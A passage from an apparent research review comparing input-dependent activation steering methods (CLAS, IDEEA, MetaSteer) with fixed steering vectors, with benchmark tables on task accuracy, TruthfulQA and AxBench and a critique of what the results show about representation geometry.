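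If a fixed shift is too rigid, steering might improve when the shift can vary between inputs. Three methods allow this to different degrees. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (CLAS; Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) changes only the strength of the shift. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses among several directions, and *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) lets the whole displacement vary.

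| Method | What varies with the input | Result against a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|
| CLAS | Strength and sign | 2 to 13 points more accurate, using the same mean-difference directions |
| IDEEA | Choice among 2 to 6 directions in each attention head | Average truthfulness score of 0.75, against 0.66 |
| MetaSteer | The whole displacement | Main benchmark tables use other comparisons, such as prompting |

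**Strength only.** CLAS replaces each activation h with

h + (c · h + c₀) v

where v is a fixed direction for each layer, and c and c₀ are learned. This is the rank-1 linear map described earlier, applied to activations. Hsu and colleagues took v from labelled prompts and learned c and c₀ from 10 examples of the desired output per task. They tested four models on 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step mathematics and positive sentiment. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

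| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Fixed | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Mean difference | Varies | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |
| Nonlinear probe | Fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Nonlinear probe | Varies | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random | Varies | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

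With the probe directions, varying the strength added 34 points on step-by-step mathematics and 22 on translation. It added only 1.5 on sentiment and lost about 5 on ornate vocabulary, but fixed strengths already worked well on these last two tasks.

The results with random directions weaken the case that the responses lie along one line and differ only in length. There is no reason to expect a random direction to lie along the response vectors, yet with a varying strength it was competitive with the probe's direction on six of the 11 tasks. On Qwen2.5-7B, it did better on average than the probe's direction at fixed strength. The learned strengths evidently contain much of the information about the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, they have about 131,000 parameters (4,097 for each of 32 layers), compared with one for the fixed strength. CLAS also intervenes at every layer, so later layers can react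 to changes in earlier ones, and the total displacement need not lie on a line.

Hsu and colleagues also compared their probe directions with those that two fine-tuning methods learned for the same tasks. The average cosines, ignoring sign, were between 0.01 and 0.05, close to chance, although the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. Like Braun's comparison of prompt types, this shows that very different vectors can lead to similar outputs, so a method's success is weak evidence about the direction in which embeddings naturally respond.

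IDEEA steers individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens, and chooses among several directions for each head. Wang and colleagues divide a head's activations into 2 to 6 clusters for truthful answers and the same number for untruthful ones. They pair the clusters one-to-one so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible. During generation, one version of the method uses the direction closest to parallel with the current activation, and another uses the direction belonging to the nearest cluster.

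On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Averaged over six models, the two versions raised this score by 34.2% and 28.5% over the unsteered models. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which adds fixed vectors at selected heads, raised it by 16.2%, and Contrastive Activation Addition raised it by 10.8%. These averages depend heavily on one model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score more than doubled from a low base. Excluding that model, the better version gained about 20%, compared with about 12% for Contrastive Activation Addition and 6% for ITI.

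Wang and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that a concept occupies several distinct regions of the activation space, but two of their results complicate this. When they let each input freely choose its nearest truthful and untruthful clusters, scores fell on all six models, by 0.033 on average compared with the nearest-cluster version. The method works better when the directions are forced to resemble one another, which would be surprising if different inputs needed very different directions.

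SEA, a baseline that applies one linear map to every activation, scored higher than either version of IDEEA on Llama 2 7B (0.87, against 0.79 for the IDEEA version with the higher overall average) and on Qwen2.5 7B. A linear map moves each activation differently without needing clusters, so separate regions aren't needed to explain why one vector failed on these models. However, SEA was inconsistent and did slightly worse than no steering on Gemma 2 2B. The methods also intervene in different places, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the geometry.

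IDEEA could test its explanation by giving each input a direction chosen for a different input, a control like the shuffled pairs used for response vectors. If the scores stayed the same, the gain would come from having several reasonable directions available, and matching them to the input would be unnecessary.

MetaSteer adjusts the matrices that determine which tokens each attention layer attends to and what information it takes from them, rather than adding a vector. The adjustments are the same for every input, but their effect on the activations varies with the text. Jafari and colleagues train them once per model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses for many concepts, then apply them to new concepts without further training.

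MetaSteer scored higher than prompting on all six models tested on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can follow instructions while expressing a given concept. On a scale of 0 to 2, MetaSteer scored 1.55 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting, and 1.59 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.53. These results don't show how MetaSteer compares with a fixed vector.

For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues averaged MetaSteer's displacement over instructions and computed the cosine similarity between that average and the fixed Contrastive Activation Addition vector. The similarity was higher for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for concepts such as how an argument is framed, which require different changes in different contexts.

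This pattern is plausible, but the second kind of concept may still have a direction. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that low alignment with one fixed vector does not rule out another. Averaging over instructions also removes the variation between their displacements. The individual displacements could vary widely even if their average matches the fixed vector perfectly, or agree closely even if it doesn't. Measuring the cosine between each instruction's displacement and the average displacement would show whether the successful interventions point the same way.
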